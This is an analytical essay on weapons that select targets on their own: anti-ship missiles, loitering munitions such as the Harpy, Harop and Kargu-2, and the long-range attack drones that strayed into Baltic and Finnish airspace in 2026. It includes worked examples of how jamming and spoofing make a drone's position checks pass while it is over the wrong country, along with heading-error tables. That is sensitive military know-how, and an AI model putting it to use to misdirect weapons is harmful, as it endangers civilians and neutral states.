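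The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), made by Lockheed Martin, is meant to combine the two. After launch from an aircraft, it flies to a first point by satellite navigation, and its own sensors are then supposed to locate and identify the target. In an early test, according to a company announcement reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, a B-1B bomber sent the missile updates, and the missile then found, verified and hit a moving ship target by itself. Defence Connect's *Lockheed Martin completes successful integration of LRASM into F-35B* describes the missile as able to pick specific ships out of a large group and less reliant on outside surveillance, data links and satellite navigation.

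If that is true, LRASM could tell a carrier from a merchant ship that looks bigger on radar, even when an enemy jams the link. The Exocets of 1982 could not make that distinction. However, both sources draw on the manufacturer's claims, and hitting one target ship does not show that a missile would avoid hitting another.

### What independent testers have confirmed

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent tester, reports to Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its January 2025 report, *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, covers LRASM 1.1, the version now in service. In March 2024, Navy jets fired four of the missiles at a moving target at sea. DOT&E concluded that LRASM could hit its target in the test's benign conditions, but it had too little data to judge the missile's effectiveness in combat. The Navy had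 put the missile into service in November 2023, before dedicated operational testing began.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a harder, more realistic test in March 2025, in which the Navy fired seven missiles at a moving target. The detailed results were to go into a classified report, and the public report still describes the data as limited. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (June 2026) described the missile as still undergoing operational testing.

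There is even less public evidence on the other two American anti-ship missiles that DOT&E covers. The Navy is developing an anti-ship Tomahawk with a seeker for finding ships, and did a quick assessment of it in the summer of 2025. DOT&E says that it has too little data to judge how effective the missile is, and that the Navy has not yet set the programme's requirements. In another report, DOT&E said that an adequate assessment would need 16 test flights.

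After launch, the Norwegian-designed Naval Strike Missile needs no support from the ship that fired it, so it relies on its own ability to find the right target. Three flights in the 2021 financial year showed potential against ships beyond the horizon. But the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) ended its oversight of the missile's operational testing in July 2025 and will not assess its effectiveness. The Navy plans to complete that testing itself in the 2027 financial year.

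None of these reports gives a public figure for how often a missile selects the intended ship when others are nearby, or how often it attacks a neutral one. Live trials are poorly suited to measuring this because the Navy clears other ships from the range for safety. Unmanned hulks could stand in for neutral ships, but testing many combinations of ships and headings would take many missiles. DOT&E notes that simulations of LRASM have included more realistic conditions than the Navy could easily create on a range. It has also told the Navy three years in a row to finish checking that the simulations are accurate.

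The public may soon learn less about such tests. In a letter of 12 August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to justify steep cuts to DOT&E and his decision to classify its weapons reports, which had been public, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

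## Loitering weapons that search an area for radars or vehicles

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. People choose an area and the kinds of radar signal that count as a target, and the Harpy flies there and waits for one. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises that an army can launch it without knowing where the target is. The crew may have no particular radar in mind, whereas the crew of an anti-ship missile intend to hit a particular ship when they fire, even if the missile ends up hitting another one.

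Boulanin and Verbruggen trace the idea of loitering weapons to the 1982 war in Lebanon, where Israeli attacks on air defences successfully combined decoy drones with missiles that home in on radar signals. Such a missile needs the radar to be on during its short flight, while a weapon that circles for hours can wait for the crew to switch the radar on. If the crew keeps the radar off all day to avoid the weapon, the attacker still gains, because the radar protects nobody while it is off.

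### From launch to dive

Before launch, operators set the area in which the weapon may attack and give it coordinates or a route to get there. The weapon turns on its seeker when it arrives. Preset rules can rank the possible targets, so that it looks for a preferred type of radar first and moves on to secondary targets if it cannot find one. When it finds a match, it dives into the source of the signal and explodes.

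Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, report that if the radar signal stops during an attack, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to waiting. But the weapon has no camera, and a lorry carrying passengers that pulls up beside the antenna doesn't change the signal, so the attack would continue.

### Nine hours of what?

A planner who sends a Harpy into an area needs to know how long it will remain a danger there, but public sources do not settle this. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that a newer version, the Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a sales page from a company other than the maker, describes missions of up to nine hours, which may include the flight to the area. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the maker, IAI, mentions "extended loitering capability" but gives no number of hours.

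Suppose soldiers launch a Harpy at 6 a.m. and it takes two hours to reach its search area. It could attack until 3 p.m. if the nine hours cover the whole flight, or until 5 p.m. if they cover only the time spent loitering.

It is unclear what the Harpy does if its time runs out before it finds a target. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that most loitering weapons in their survey destroy themselves in that case, but they do not say whether the Harpy does, and IAI's brochure does not cover the point. The Harpy may well destroy itself too, but the mechanism could presumably fail, as the timers in scattered mines did. The largest loitering weapons in the survey carry payloads of up to 32 kg, so a failure could leave a large dud.

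The accounts also differ on whether a person can intervene. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the original Harpy works alone, while the Harpy NG also has a mode with an operator. In its brochure, IAI calls the current Harpy "fully autonomous" and does not mention an operator. The accounts may differ because they describe different versions, or because IAI chose the description it thinks will sell. IAI also claims "unmatched mission success in combat" in the brochure, without naming a battle.

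### An operator for the Harop

The Harop, which IAI developed from the Harpy, can work with an operator who watches through its cameras. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its optical and infrared sensors search for predefined types of target, and the operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. The operator can then tell the weapon to resume loitering, destroy itself or, in some cases, fly home.

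The Harop also has a fully autonomous mode, which armies seem to reserve for attacks on air defences. They seem to prefer an operator for valuable targets such as armoured vehicles. That division makes sense because a radar emits a distinctive signal, whereas the weapon has to distinguish a vehicle from everything else on the ground.

Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in the loop when it used Harops in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. The Harops hit six Armenian military targets, including artillery, air-defence systems, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. A weapon that homes only on radar could not have targeted the bus, because a bus emits no radar signal. An operator can stop a bad attack, but adding one also lets the weapon attack a much wider range of targets, so the safety of people on a bus depends on what the operator sees and decides.

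IAI later combined the two approaches in a smaller weapon, the Mini Harpy. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes the company as saying that operators keep control "up to the last moment", while IAI's product page lists a choice between a person in the loop and fully autonomous operation. Both descriptions can be accurate because the user picks the mode, so nobody can tell from the type of weapon alone whether a person approved a particular attack.

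### Brimstone and the empty area

The British missile Brimstone can search a preset area for armoured vehicles, which endangers friendly forces because a friendly tank also fits its target profile. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the missile works on its own once launched in this mode, although crews can instead guide it with a laser. Missiles fired together can coordinate so that they do not all hit the same vehicle.

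The operator of such a missile can set its search area, altitude and minimum flight time. The minimum flight time presumably helps keep the missile from attacking while it is still over the launching side's own troops. Boulanin and Verbruggen take their account of the operator's check for civilians and friendly forces from Kongsberg, the Norwegian maker of the Naval Strike Missile, and apply it to Brimstone too. Their account is therefore better evidence of how designers expect crews to use such weapons than of what British crews have done.

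Searching an empty area is safer because there are fewer people to hurt and fewer objects for the software to mistake for targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition gets worse quickly as the surroundings become more cluttered or the weather deteriorates. Clutter tends to be worst where people live, so the software is likely to make the most mistakes in populated areas, where they do the most harm.

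The table compares the three weapons. Its last column shows how little the public accounts settle about a search that finds nothing.

| Weapon | What it searches for | Control after launch | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar signals | None in the original version; accounts of the newer one differ | Most loitering weapons destroy themselves, but the accounts do not confirm this for Harpy |
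| Harop | Radar signals, or types of target seen through its cameras | With an operator, until a few seconds before impact | The operator can order self-destruction or, in some cases, a return to base |
| Brimstone, searching an area | Armoured vehicles | None in this mode | Boulanin and Verbruggen do not say |

### What a radar signal leaves out

A radar signal is in some ways an excellent target profile, because few civilian objects emit anything like the signal of an air-defence radar and a seeker can detect it at night or through cloud. But the signal shows only that a radar of a certain type is switched on, not who owns it, who is standing beside it or whether there is still a military reason to destroy it.

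Both sides in a war can own the same type of air-defence system. In 2020 Libya's government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that American-designed Hawk air-defence missiles protected the airports at Tripoli and Misrata on the government's side. The panel had earlier reported Hawks defending Jufrah, where it also identified jets supporting Haftar.

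Hawk batteries use radar to find and track aircraft. A weapon set to attack their signals might have matched radars on either side, unless its seeker could detect a difference between them. Without such a difference, only the search area would have kept it away from the wrong radars. Two of the sites were also airports, where civilians may well be near the radar.

Vehicles also change hands. The panel found an armoured personnel carrier on the government's side that it thought might have been captured from Haftar's forces. A target profile based on shape would have matched the vehicle equally well before and after any capture.

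Waiting for a signal can also lead a weapon to attack the wrong side's radar. Suppose there are two identical radars in the search area. The enemy crew expect an attack, so they switch theirs on for only five minutes in each hour. The other radar belongs to a neutral or friendly force that expects no attack and leaves it on all day. If the weapon arrives at a random moment and attacks the first match, it will find the enemy radar off, and so attack the wrong one, at least 55 times in 60 (about 92 per cent).

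The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general problem with this profile. The weapon can circle for hours to catch a radar crew that rarely transmits, but if someone else's radar is already transmitting, it attacks that one instead of waiting. Better hardware would not help if the two signals are identical. The planner has to know about the second radar and exclude it from the search area.

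A target can also be present without emitting a signal. The UN panel described Pantsir air-defence crews on Haftar's side who relied on cameras instead of radar to avoid jamming, though they still lost many of their systems. A weapon that homed in only on radar would have had no signal to follow, and its operator might have concluded that the area was empty.

### A catalogue built from public claims

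Most of what outsiders know about these weapons comes from their sellers. Bode and Watts, who study war and military technology, gathered such material on 24 loitering munitions from ten countries. At least 16 states have acquired one or more of them. Bode and Watts wrote an entry for each weapon describing how it flies, how it handles targets and what part a person plays, instead of coding its features as numbers, as earlier datasets had done.

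Bode and Watts chose the 24 weapons to include some from leading makers, some from newer ones and some that had seen combat, so the sample is not random. They also included a few that never entered service. They left out Iran's Shahed drones, partly because they had too little information and partly because it was unclear whether the Shaheds count as loitering munitions.

All 24 weapons appear to have some automatic navigation. Makers advertise most of them as needing a person to approve each target, and a majority reportedly have a way to call off an attack. At least eight appear to have software that recognises targets or objects. Only three are mainly for attacking radars, while 14 can carry a fragmentation warhead designed to be used against people.

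A weapon with recognition software may still need a person's permission to attack. The maker of the Australian Drone40, one of the eight weapons, says the drone will never attack a target without a person's confirmation. In other cases, "autonomous" means only that the weapon can follow a moving target after an operator has selected it.

Bode and Watts conclude that the weapons appear to have a latent ability to select and strike targets without further human action. They also argue that targeting by sensor has made it harder to predict where, when and against whom a weapon will use force, and that the quality of human control already appears to have declined. The catalogue reasonably supports the claim about latent ability. The claim about declining control needs evidence of how crews use the weapons. Armies do not publish the rules under which their crews may fire, and Bode and Watts acknowledge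 that public material cannot provide this evidence.

It is also unclear what to compare the weapons with. Supporters say a loitering munition may let its users tell soldiers from civilians better than a mortar or rocket can. Bode and Watts reply that it also adds uncertainty about where the strike will fall. Both points seem right, but they apply to different ways of using the weapon. An operator with a camera can call off an attack when a child walks into view, while a mortar crew can't stop a shell already in the air. Without an operator, the people who launch the weapon know what type of target it will hit, but not which one or when.

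Sources disagree on even simple facts about these weapons. Bode and Watts give the Mini Harpy's advertised weight as 40 kg, Janes reports 45 kg and IAI now lists 50 kg, perhaps because the design has changed. The disagreement over the Orbiter 1K, another Israeli weapon, is more important because it concerns whom the weapon endangers. Boulanin and Verbruggen count it among the four loitering weapons that can attack without human involvement, and think armies reserve that mode for attacking air defences. Bode and Watts class it as mainly an anti-personnel weapon.

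### One paragraph about Libya

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that weighs 7 kg and can fly for half an hour. Many news reports in 2021 presented it as the first weapon to have hunted people on its own. They relied on a single paragraph in the UN panel's report, which is more than 500 pages long. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, draws on the same paragraph.

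The UN Panel of Experts on Libya describes an offensive by the Tripoli government's forces in which Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The panel gives the Kargu-2 as an example of these systems and mentions "other loitering munitions". It says the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it calls "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

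The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon carried out any particular attack. The government's side also had larger, remotely piloted Turkish drones, which could have hit the convoys. The panel also does not say that a Kargu-2 selected a target by itself. An operator may still use a link with a weapon that can work without one.

A weapon can attack without a data link and without searching for a target. In a 2018 promotional video from STM, the Kargu-2's maker, the user could enter a target's coordinates and leave the weapon to fly there. In that case a person chooses the place, as with an ordinary guided missile. The panel's word "find" suggests that it meant more than this, but the panel did not explain in that paragraph what the weapon was looking for or how it would have recognised it.

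Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the paragraph also does not say a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Bode and Watts think the report implies human harm, partly because it mentions "significant casualties" in the fighting, but in the panel's text that phrase refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems. Their crews may well have died with them, but the panel does not attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2.

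The date of the attack is also uncertain. Accounts often place it in March 2020, but the government announced its offensive on 27 March, and the panel says only that the hunting down came afterwards. The panel's table of embargo violations lists 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2. The weapon could have arrived earlier, so March is still possible, but the attack could have taken place at any point over several weeks.

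Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported the response of STM's chief executive, who said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. But before the UN report, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and afterwards it stopped calling the weapon autonomous. Bode and Watts think the company changed its language and not the technology. That seems likely, but it does not show which description was accurate. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the technology before the report and a reason to play it down afterwards.

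The panel lists the Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey transferred to Libya in breach of the embargo, and it evidently believed that the weapon could attack without a data link to an operator. But investigators would need the mission settings or control station records to establish that one did so. They can identify the type of weapon from wreckage, but they may not be able to tell whether anyone was watching through the camera.

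The panel's table also lists a Harpy, which the panel identified on 6 April 2020 among the equipment for the government's side. There is far less doubt that a Harpy can choose a target by itself, since IAI sells it for that purpose. The panel's phrase "other loitering munitions" could include the Harpy, but the paragraph containing it does not describe a Harpy attack.

### When such a search may be lawful

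Defenders of these weapons argue that a search can be judged only by knowing where and when it takes place. Boulanin and Verbruggen record this dispute over robotic sentry guns, such as those South Korea developed for its border with the North. Critics held that a gun that could not tell civilians from soldiers, or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, would always be unlawful if it fired on its own. Others replied that it could be lawful where it was reasonable to expect no civilians and the use of force would be proportionate, such as in the Korean demilitarised zone.

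The same reasoning can justify a loitering weapon. Suppose a commander knows that a stretch of desert contains one enemy air-defence battery and no civilians, and sends a weapon that attacks only that battery's type of radar and stops after 20 minutes. The weapon cannot recognise a civilian, but it does not need to if none are there. The commander cannot predict exactly when it will attack, but can predict with some confidence what it will hit. This is a good answer to the claim that such weapons are inherently unpredictable.

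Relying on the commander's knowledge is less convincing for a nine-hour search, because that knowledge goes out of date. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any given hour that civilians come close enough to the radar for an attack to hurt them. The chance of this happening at least once is about 0.7 per cent in 20 minutes and 17 per cent in nine hours. The risk of harm is lower, because the civilians may leave before the weapon attacks. But a check that was good enough for the 20-minute search would not be good enough for the nine-hour one, even with the same weapon and target.

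The Harpy has a narrow target profile but can search for a long time. Many newer weapons have a broader profile and a shorter search. The Kargu-2, for example, can fly for only half an hour but can attack many kinds of target, including vehicles and parked aircraft. Several of the small weapons in Bode and Watts's catalogue are advertised by their makers for fighting in cities, where a commander can hardly assume that no civilians are present, and a short flight does not make up for that risk. Most of these weapons are supposed to have an operator. If one were used in a city without an operator, its use could not be legally defended on the grounds that the area was empty.

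Bode and Watts want binding rules that keep autonomous loitering weapons out of populated areas and limit how long and how far they may search. Supporters of the desert example could accept much of this, since their own argument depends on the same limits. They would still disagree with Bode and Watts about whether a person must assess each target. A defender of the Harpy would say that, over an empty desert, the person who set the search area and the target signal had already made that assessment.

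## Long-range attack drones on preset routes

A long-range attack drone is less autonomous than a Harpy. People choose the target before launch and enter its coordinates and a route. The drone flies the route, dives at the end and explodes. In its basic form it has no target profile, so it doesn't check what is at the coordinates. It can't detect that someone entered the wrong ones or that it is diving in the wrong place.

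An early example is the V-1, which Germany began firing at London in June 1944. An autopilot held a preset heading while a small propeller in the nose, turned by the passing air, drove a counter. When the counter reached a preset number, the missile dived. Some accounts of the Kettering Bug describe nearly the same counter, and unexpected wind threw both weapons off target. The Germans could tolerate this error because London was such a large target.

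Today's versions include the Iranian Shahed, which Russia builds under the name Geran, several Ukrainian designs, and LUCAS, a cheap American drone that resembles the Shahed. Some variants carry a camera or a radio link, but the basic mission is still to fly to fixed coordinates. Satellite navigation has largely solved the problem of wind, since the drone can measure its position over the ground and steer back to its route. It also makes the drone depend on faint radio signals that an enemy can block or imitate, a weakness the V-1 didn't have because it received no such signals.

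In 2026 this became a problem for countries that were not at war. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic, close to Estonia and Finland, and dozens of its drones ended up over NATO states.

### A year of stray drones

The first three incidents of the spring came within about 48 hours, according to Military Times. On the night of 23 March, a Ukrainian drone crossed Belarus and came down in the Varėna district of south-eastern Lithuania, after an attack on the Russian port of Primorsk. At about 2.30 a.m. on 25 March, a drone entered Latvia from Russia and exploded in the Krāslava region, about ten minutes after radar detected it. At 3.43 a.m. another drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga, a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. The impact injured nobody and did not affect the plant's output. Air defences intercepted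 none of the three drones.

On 29 March two drones came down near Kouvola in south-eastern Finland. The Finnish air force had sent up a fighter to identify what the defence ministry called "low-flying slow objects" (Euronews, 2026). Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said that no one had intercepted the drones (Kyiv Independent, *Downed Ukrainian drone identified in Finland*). One still had an unexploded warhead, which the authorities destroyed in a controlled detonation (Inayatullah, 2026, *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead*). A third drone turned up two days later on the ice of a lake near the Russian border, and a fourth in April.

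In early May several drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one crashed at an oil storage site in the eastern city of Rēzekne. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that the depot was empty. On 14 May Prime Minister Evika Siliņa announced that she would resign. *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) says that the incident exposed deep tensions over national security within her coalition, so the drone probably triggered the crisis without being its only cause.

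On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over central Estonia, the first time a NATO jet had done so there. French jets shot down another over Latvia in June, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026).

On 14 August NATO fighters shot down a drone over the Balvi region of eastern Latvia. LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'* reports that an Italian Eurofighter shot it down. Despite its headline, the article says the drone was probably Ukrainian and had taken part in a four-hour attack on the region around St Petersburg.

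Two more drones entered Latvia, on 1 and 2 November. The Latvian military thought the first was a Russian Geran, which flew back into Russia, and the second was Ukrainian, according to EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026). The second crashed in Latvia, and searchers had not found it a day later.

On the night of 10 to 11 November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states while Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga. One of the warnings to take shelter covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that the drone was over Lithuania. On 27 November an unidentified drone briefly crossed into Latvia near Ludza. Russia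 was fighting off a drone attack on the Leningrad region that night, according to Fakti.bg's *Another Violation of NATO Airspace*.

Estonia has published the fullest count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace on 12 days in 2026 and that six of them had come down there, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). Most of the others stayed for only minutes. The true number may be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. In August someone found the remains of a drone near Aakre, and the air force had no record of when it arrived.

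### How the checks can pass in the wrong country

The drone uses the same position estimate to follow its route, stay inside any permitted area and detect that it has arrived. If that estimate is wrong, all three checks can pass while the drone is over another country.

Suppose a drone is flying north at 180 km/h toward a target. A border runs parallel to the route, 30 km to the west, and the drone is programmed to stay within 20 km of the route. These numbers are invented.

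First, suppose the enemy jams the satellite signals for the last 200 km. The drone must then calculate its position from its heading, airspeed and the time. A 30 km/h wind is blowing from the east, which the drone can no longer measure. Over the 67 minutes this stretch takes, the wind carries the drone 33 km west. Because the calculation leaves out the wind, the drone's estimated position stays exactly on the route.

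Suppose spoofed signals place the drone 40 km east of its real position. The correction that normally keeps it on course then steers it west until its estimated position is back on the route, which leaves the drone 40 km west of the route.

| Check | Drone's own estimate | Real position after jamming | Real position after spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the route | 0 km | 33 km west | 40 km west |
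| Stay within 20 km of the route | Limit kept | 13 km beyond the limit | 20 km beyond the limit |
| Border 30 km west of the route | Not crossed | 3 km inside the neighbouring country | 10 km inside the neighbouring country |
| Distance from the target at the dive | 0 km | 33 km | 40 km |

In both cases the drone dives on what it has calculated to be the target. Anyone reviewing the program before launch would have found nothing wrong. The plan failed because it assumed that the estimated position would match the real one, which no setting can ensure.

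A drone could be programmed to respond to jamming by aborting when the signals disappear, but if it comes down where it loses them, it may land in the same neighbouring country with its explosives on board. An abort rule would also let the enemy stop every attack by jamming alone, which gives the attacker a reason to leave it out. Successful spoofing might not trigger the rule.

A small heading error can also carry a drone far off course. If nothing corrects the error, the sideways miss equals the distance flown multiplied by the sine of the error.

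| Constant heading error | Miss after 100 km | Miss after 500 km | Miss after 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.9 km | 4 km | 9 km |
| 1° | 1.7 km | 9 km | 17 km |
| 3° | 5 km | 26 km | 52 km |
| 5° | 9 km | 44 km | 87 km |

Some of Ukraine's targets were up to 1,000 km from its territory, and Military Times notes that flights this long can magnify minor errors. Over 1,000 km, a constant heading error of just under three degrees puts a drone 50 km off target. A drone sent to attack Ust-Luga could crash at Auvere instead if the error were in that direction.

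That calculation assumes that the drone flew the whole way without a correction. While satellite navigation works, the drone keeps correcting its course, so error builds up only over the distance flown since its last good position. A drone that loses its signals 100 km from Ust-Luga would miss by 50 km only if its heading were off by 30 degrees, which is not a minor error.

Wind can cause a larger error over a short distance. In the jamming example, the crosswind pushes the drone about as far off course as a heading error of nine and a half degrees would. Jamming can therefore make a drone miss without steering it, by removing the correction and leaving the drone with the same problem that defeated the crews of 1918 and 1944.

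Some of the year's flights strayed much further than these. On 11 November one drone reached the Krabi area of Estonia after flying over Lithuania and Latvia. Herem said nobody could give a substantiated explanation for its course. The drone probably went off course long before the end of its flight, since it had already crossed two other countries. A false position, a fault or a wrong setting could have caused this, but this is a guess.

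### What investigators could establish

Finland published the clearest finding. On 9 September, its police and border guard announced that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had pushed off course the four drones found in Finland in March and April. Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* identifies the weather as wind. The investigators found that nobody had aimed the drones at Finland. They relied on technical examinations, monitoring data and information from other countries, including Ukraine, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său*.

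Finnish police first identified the drone with the unexploded warhead as an AN196, a Ukrainian long-range type, but later said that all four drones were of a smaller type. Defence24's *Fallen drone mystery* then questioned whether drones with such a short range could have taken off from Ukraine. The inquiry concluded that they came from Ukraine. But Jyri Siitari, who led the border guard's investigation, said in Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), a Finnish news report, that Finland could trace their routes over the Gulf but could not tell exactly where they had started.

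The same report says that each of the four drones that came down in Finland carried a few kilograms of explosive. One exploded when it hit trees. The other three did not explode, possibly because they never reached the point where they were meant to dive, and the authorities had to blow them up. The final explosion is supposed to leave no live weapon behind, but these three were as dangerous as dud mines to anyone walking in the forest.

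Police investigated the cases as suspected negligent endangerment of the public. They had an explanation for how the drones arrived, but a Finnish prosecutor closed the cases after finding no grounds to hold anyone criminally liable.

Estonian investigators learned much less about the Auvere drone. In March the head of the country's Internal Security Service said it was Ukrainian. Prosecutors consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned a forensic examination. They later closed the case without establishing the drone's origin because the collision and explosion had left too little of it, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*. Herem's tally still counts it as Ukrainian, which is probably right, given the attack on Ust-Luga the same night.

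An earlier Estonian case, about a drone that came down in August 2025, ended in much the same way. ComplexDiscovery reports that investigators could not establish the drone's exact route or whose actions had brought it to Estonia, and that collecting more evidence would have required help from Russia. The prosecutor said this cooperation was not functioning.

### Deliberate redirection or a by-product

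Most officials in the region blame Russian electronic warfare for the stray drones. They disagree, or say nothing, about whether Russia means to send the drones into NATO countries.

Heorhii Tykhyi, the spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry, accused Russia of redirecting drones into the Baltic states on purpose and combining this with propaganda. The foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, had said on 10 May that investigations proved Russia was "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". Rushton, in *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*, takes this to mean that Russia deliberately redirected them into neighbouring countries. Taken literally, Sybiha's words mean only that Russia pushed the drones away from their targets, which any defender would try to do. Tykhyi's claim needs more evidence because it is also about where Russia wanted them to go.

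In March the deputy chief of Latvia's joint staff, Egils Leščinskis, said that the Krāslava drone had most likely veered off course or been affected by electronic warfare. In August the military attributed the Balvi incursion to "Russian electromagnetic warfare" but did not say that Russia had chosen Latvia as the destination.

Reports from Traficom, the Finnish communications authority, suggest that the incursions are a by-product of Russian jamming. Traficom said in *Aviation prepared for GPS interference* (2024) that interference had intensified when Ukraine began attacking Russian energy sites with drones in January 2024, and that it was most likely a side effect of Russia protecting itself. In *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026), Traficom again linked the interference to what it calls self-protection jamming. Airliners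 over southern and central Finland encounter the interference around the clock. Ships in the Gulf of Finland have gone off course because of jamming and false positions, according to Inside GNSS. Interference this broad and constant does not look like an effort to steer particular drones.

The public evidence doesn't rule out deliberate diversion either. Traficom says that its monitoring cannot show intent, and that it detected both jamming and spoofing in the spring of 2026. Jamming only deprives a drone of its position, so wind and small errors determine where it goes, whereas spoofing can steer it in a particular direction. The published Finnish finding mentions only jamming, which makes it more likely that those four drones went off course as a by-product of the interference.

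Even proof of spoofing would not settle the other cases. Ust-Luga's defenders want the drones to go somewhere else, and Estonia is less than 50 km away, so they could push a drone over the border without having chosen Estonia or caring where it went. To prove Tykhyi's claim, investigators would need something like Russian orders, or recorded false signals that steered drones towards the border when another direction would have protected the port equally well. Nobody has published such evidence.

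According to Herem, thousands of drones had attacked Russian targets near Estonia, and 39 had entered Estonian airspace. If the total was 3,000, that is 1.3 per cent. He used the low share to argue that Ukraine was not deliberately routing its drones through Estonia, but it also makes large-scale redirection by Russia less likely. This argument has limits, because he put the success rate of Russian air defences against petrol-engined drones at up to 80 per cent, so perhaps only 600 of the assumed 3,000 survived long enough to stray far. About one in 15 of those would have entered Estonia, which is still a small share for a campaign of redirection but is compatible with an occasional attempt.

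Herem attributed the flights partly to electronic warfare, but he also mentioned human or technical error in a drone's settings and damage from Russian air defences. These other causes have had less attention, perhaps because neither side gains much by discussing them. A wrong setting would be Ukraine's own fault and would lead the drone astray without any interference.

Moscow instead accuses the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace, a claim they reject as disinformation, according to dpa-AFX's *Estland* (2026). On 19 May Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without offering proof, that Ukrainian drone personnel were already at Latvian bases, and added that the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known. When a drone strays into a country because of a navigation error, that country can therefore also face a threat from the state whose jamming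 may have caused the error.

Identifying a wreck as Ukrainian may become less useful for determining who launched the drone. Lithuanian intelligence believes that Russia is considering attacks on critical infrastructure in the region with captured Ukrainian-made drones, according to UNIAN's *Українських ударні дрони прилетіли у Фінляндію*. The wreckage from such an attack would look much like that of a Ukrainian drone that had strayed. Investigators would need to know the route or recover the mission settings to tell the two apart. At Auvere, they could not even confirm the drone's origin.

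My best reading of this evidence would be too strong if it called every incident an accident.

By the autumn, Russia had months of public evidence that armed drones were flying out of areas it jammed and into neighbouring countries, and the interference continued. This may have been reckless, but it does not show that Russia chose where the drones came down.

### Russian drones over Poland and the Baltic states

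In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in one night, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia denied planning to hit targets there. Russian drones are subject to the same navigation problem as any others, so one over Poland could in principle also have strayed off course.

The main difference is what the launching side stood to gain. Ukraine depends on the countries its drones strayed into, and it apologised to Finland and Latvia. Russia might have wanted to find out how NATO would respond. That possible motive and the number of drones in a single night make a deliberate flight more plausible in the Polish case, but both are circumstantial evidence, and neither establishes what route someone entered before launch.

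Other Russian drones had already entered the Baltic states. In July 2025 two Gerbera drones crossed into Lithuania from Belarus. Searchers found the second at a military training ground about 100 km inside the country, with roughly 2 kg of explosive on board. In September Latvia recovered pieces of another from a beach in the west of the country.

The Geran drone that entered Latvia on 1 November 2026 stayed for 19 minutes before returning to Russia. The Latvian military identified it using surveillance and interceptor data and after consulting Ukraine, according to InternetUA's *Порушення повітряного простору Латвії* (2026). The identification established the drone's probable type, but not whether the detour was part of its preset route. Later that month, Poland again accused Moscow of deliberately violating Polish airspace, this time with a reconnaissance drone.

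### What governments asked for and changed

Neighbouring governments asked Ukraine to take more care before launching drones. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said his country had urged Kyiv to tighten its control of them. On 21 May Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said Ukraine had to be more precise. Ukraine offered to send experts, and one of its officials described "daily contact" with the Baltic states about preventing further incidents but did not specify any measures.

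More careful planning can remove wrong settings and keep routes farther from borders, but a drone may still leave its route once the signals fail. Jonatan Vseviov, the top civil servant in Estonia's foreign ministry, blamed Russian jamming and said the only real solution was an end to the war. Siitari likewise expected that drones could keep reaching Finland as long as the war lasted and Ukraine had targets nearby.

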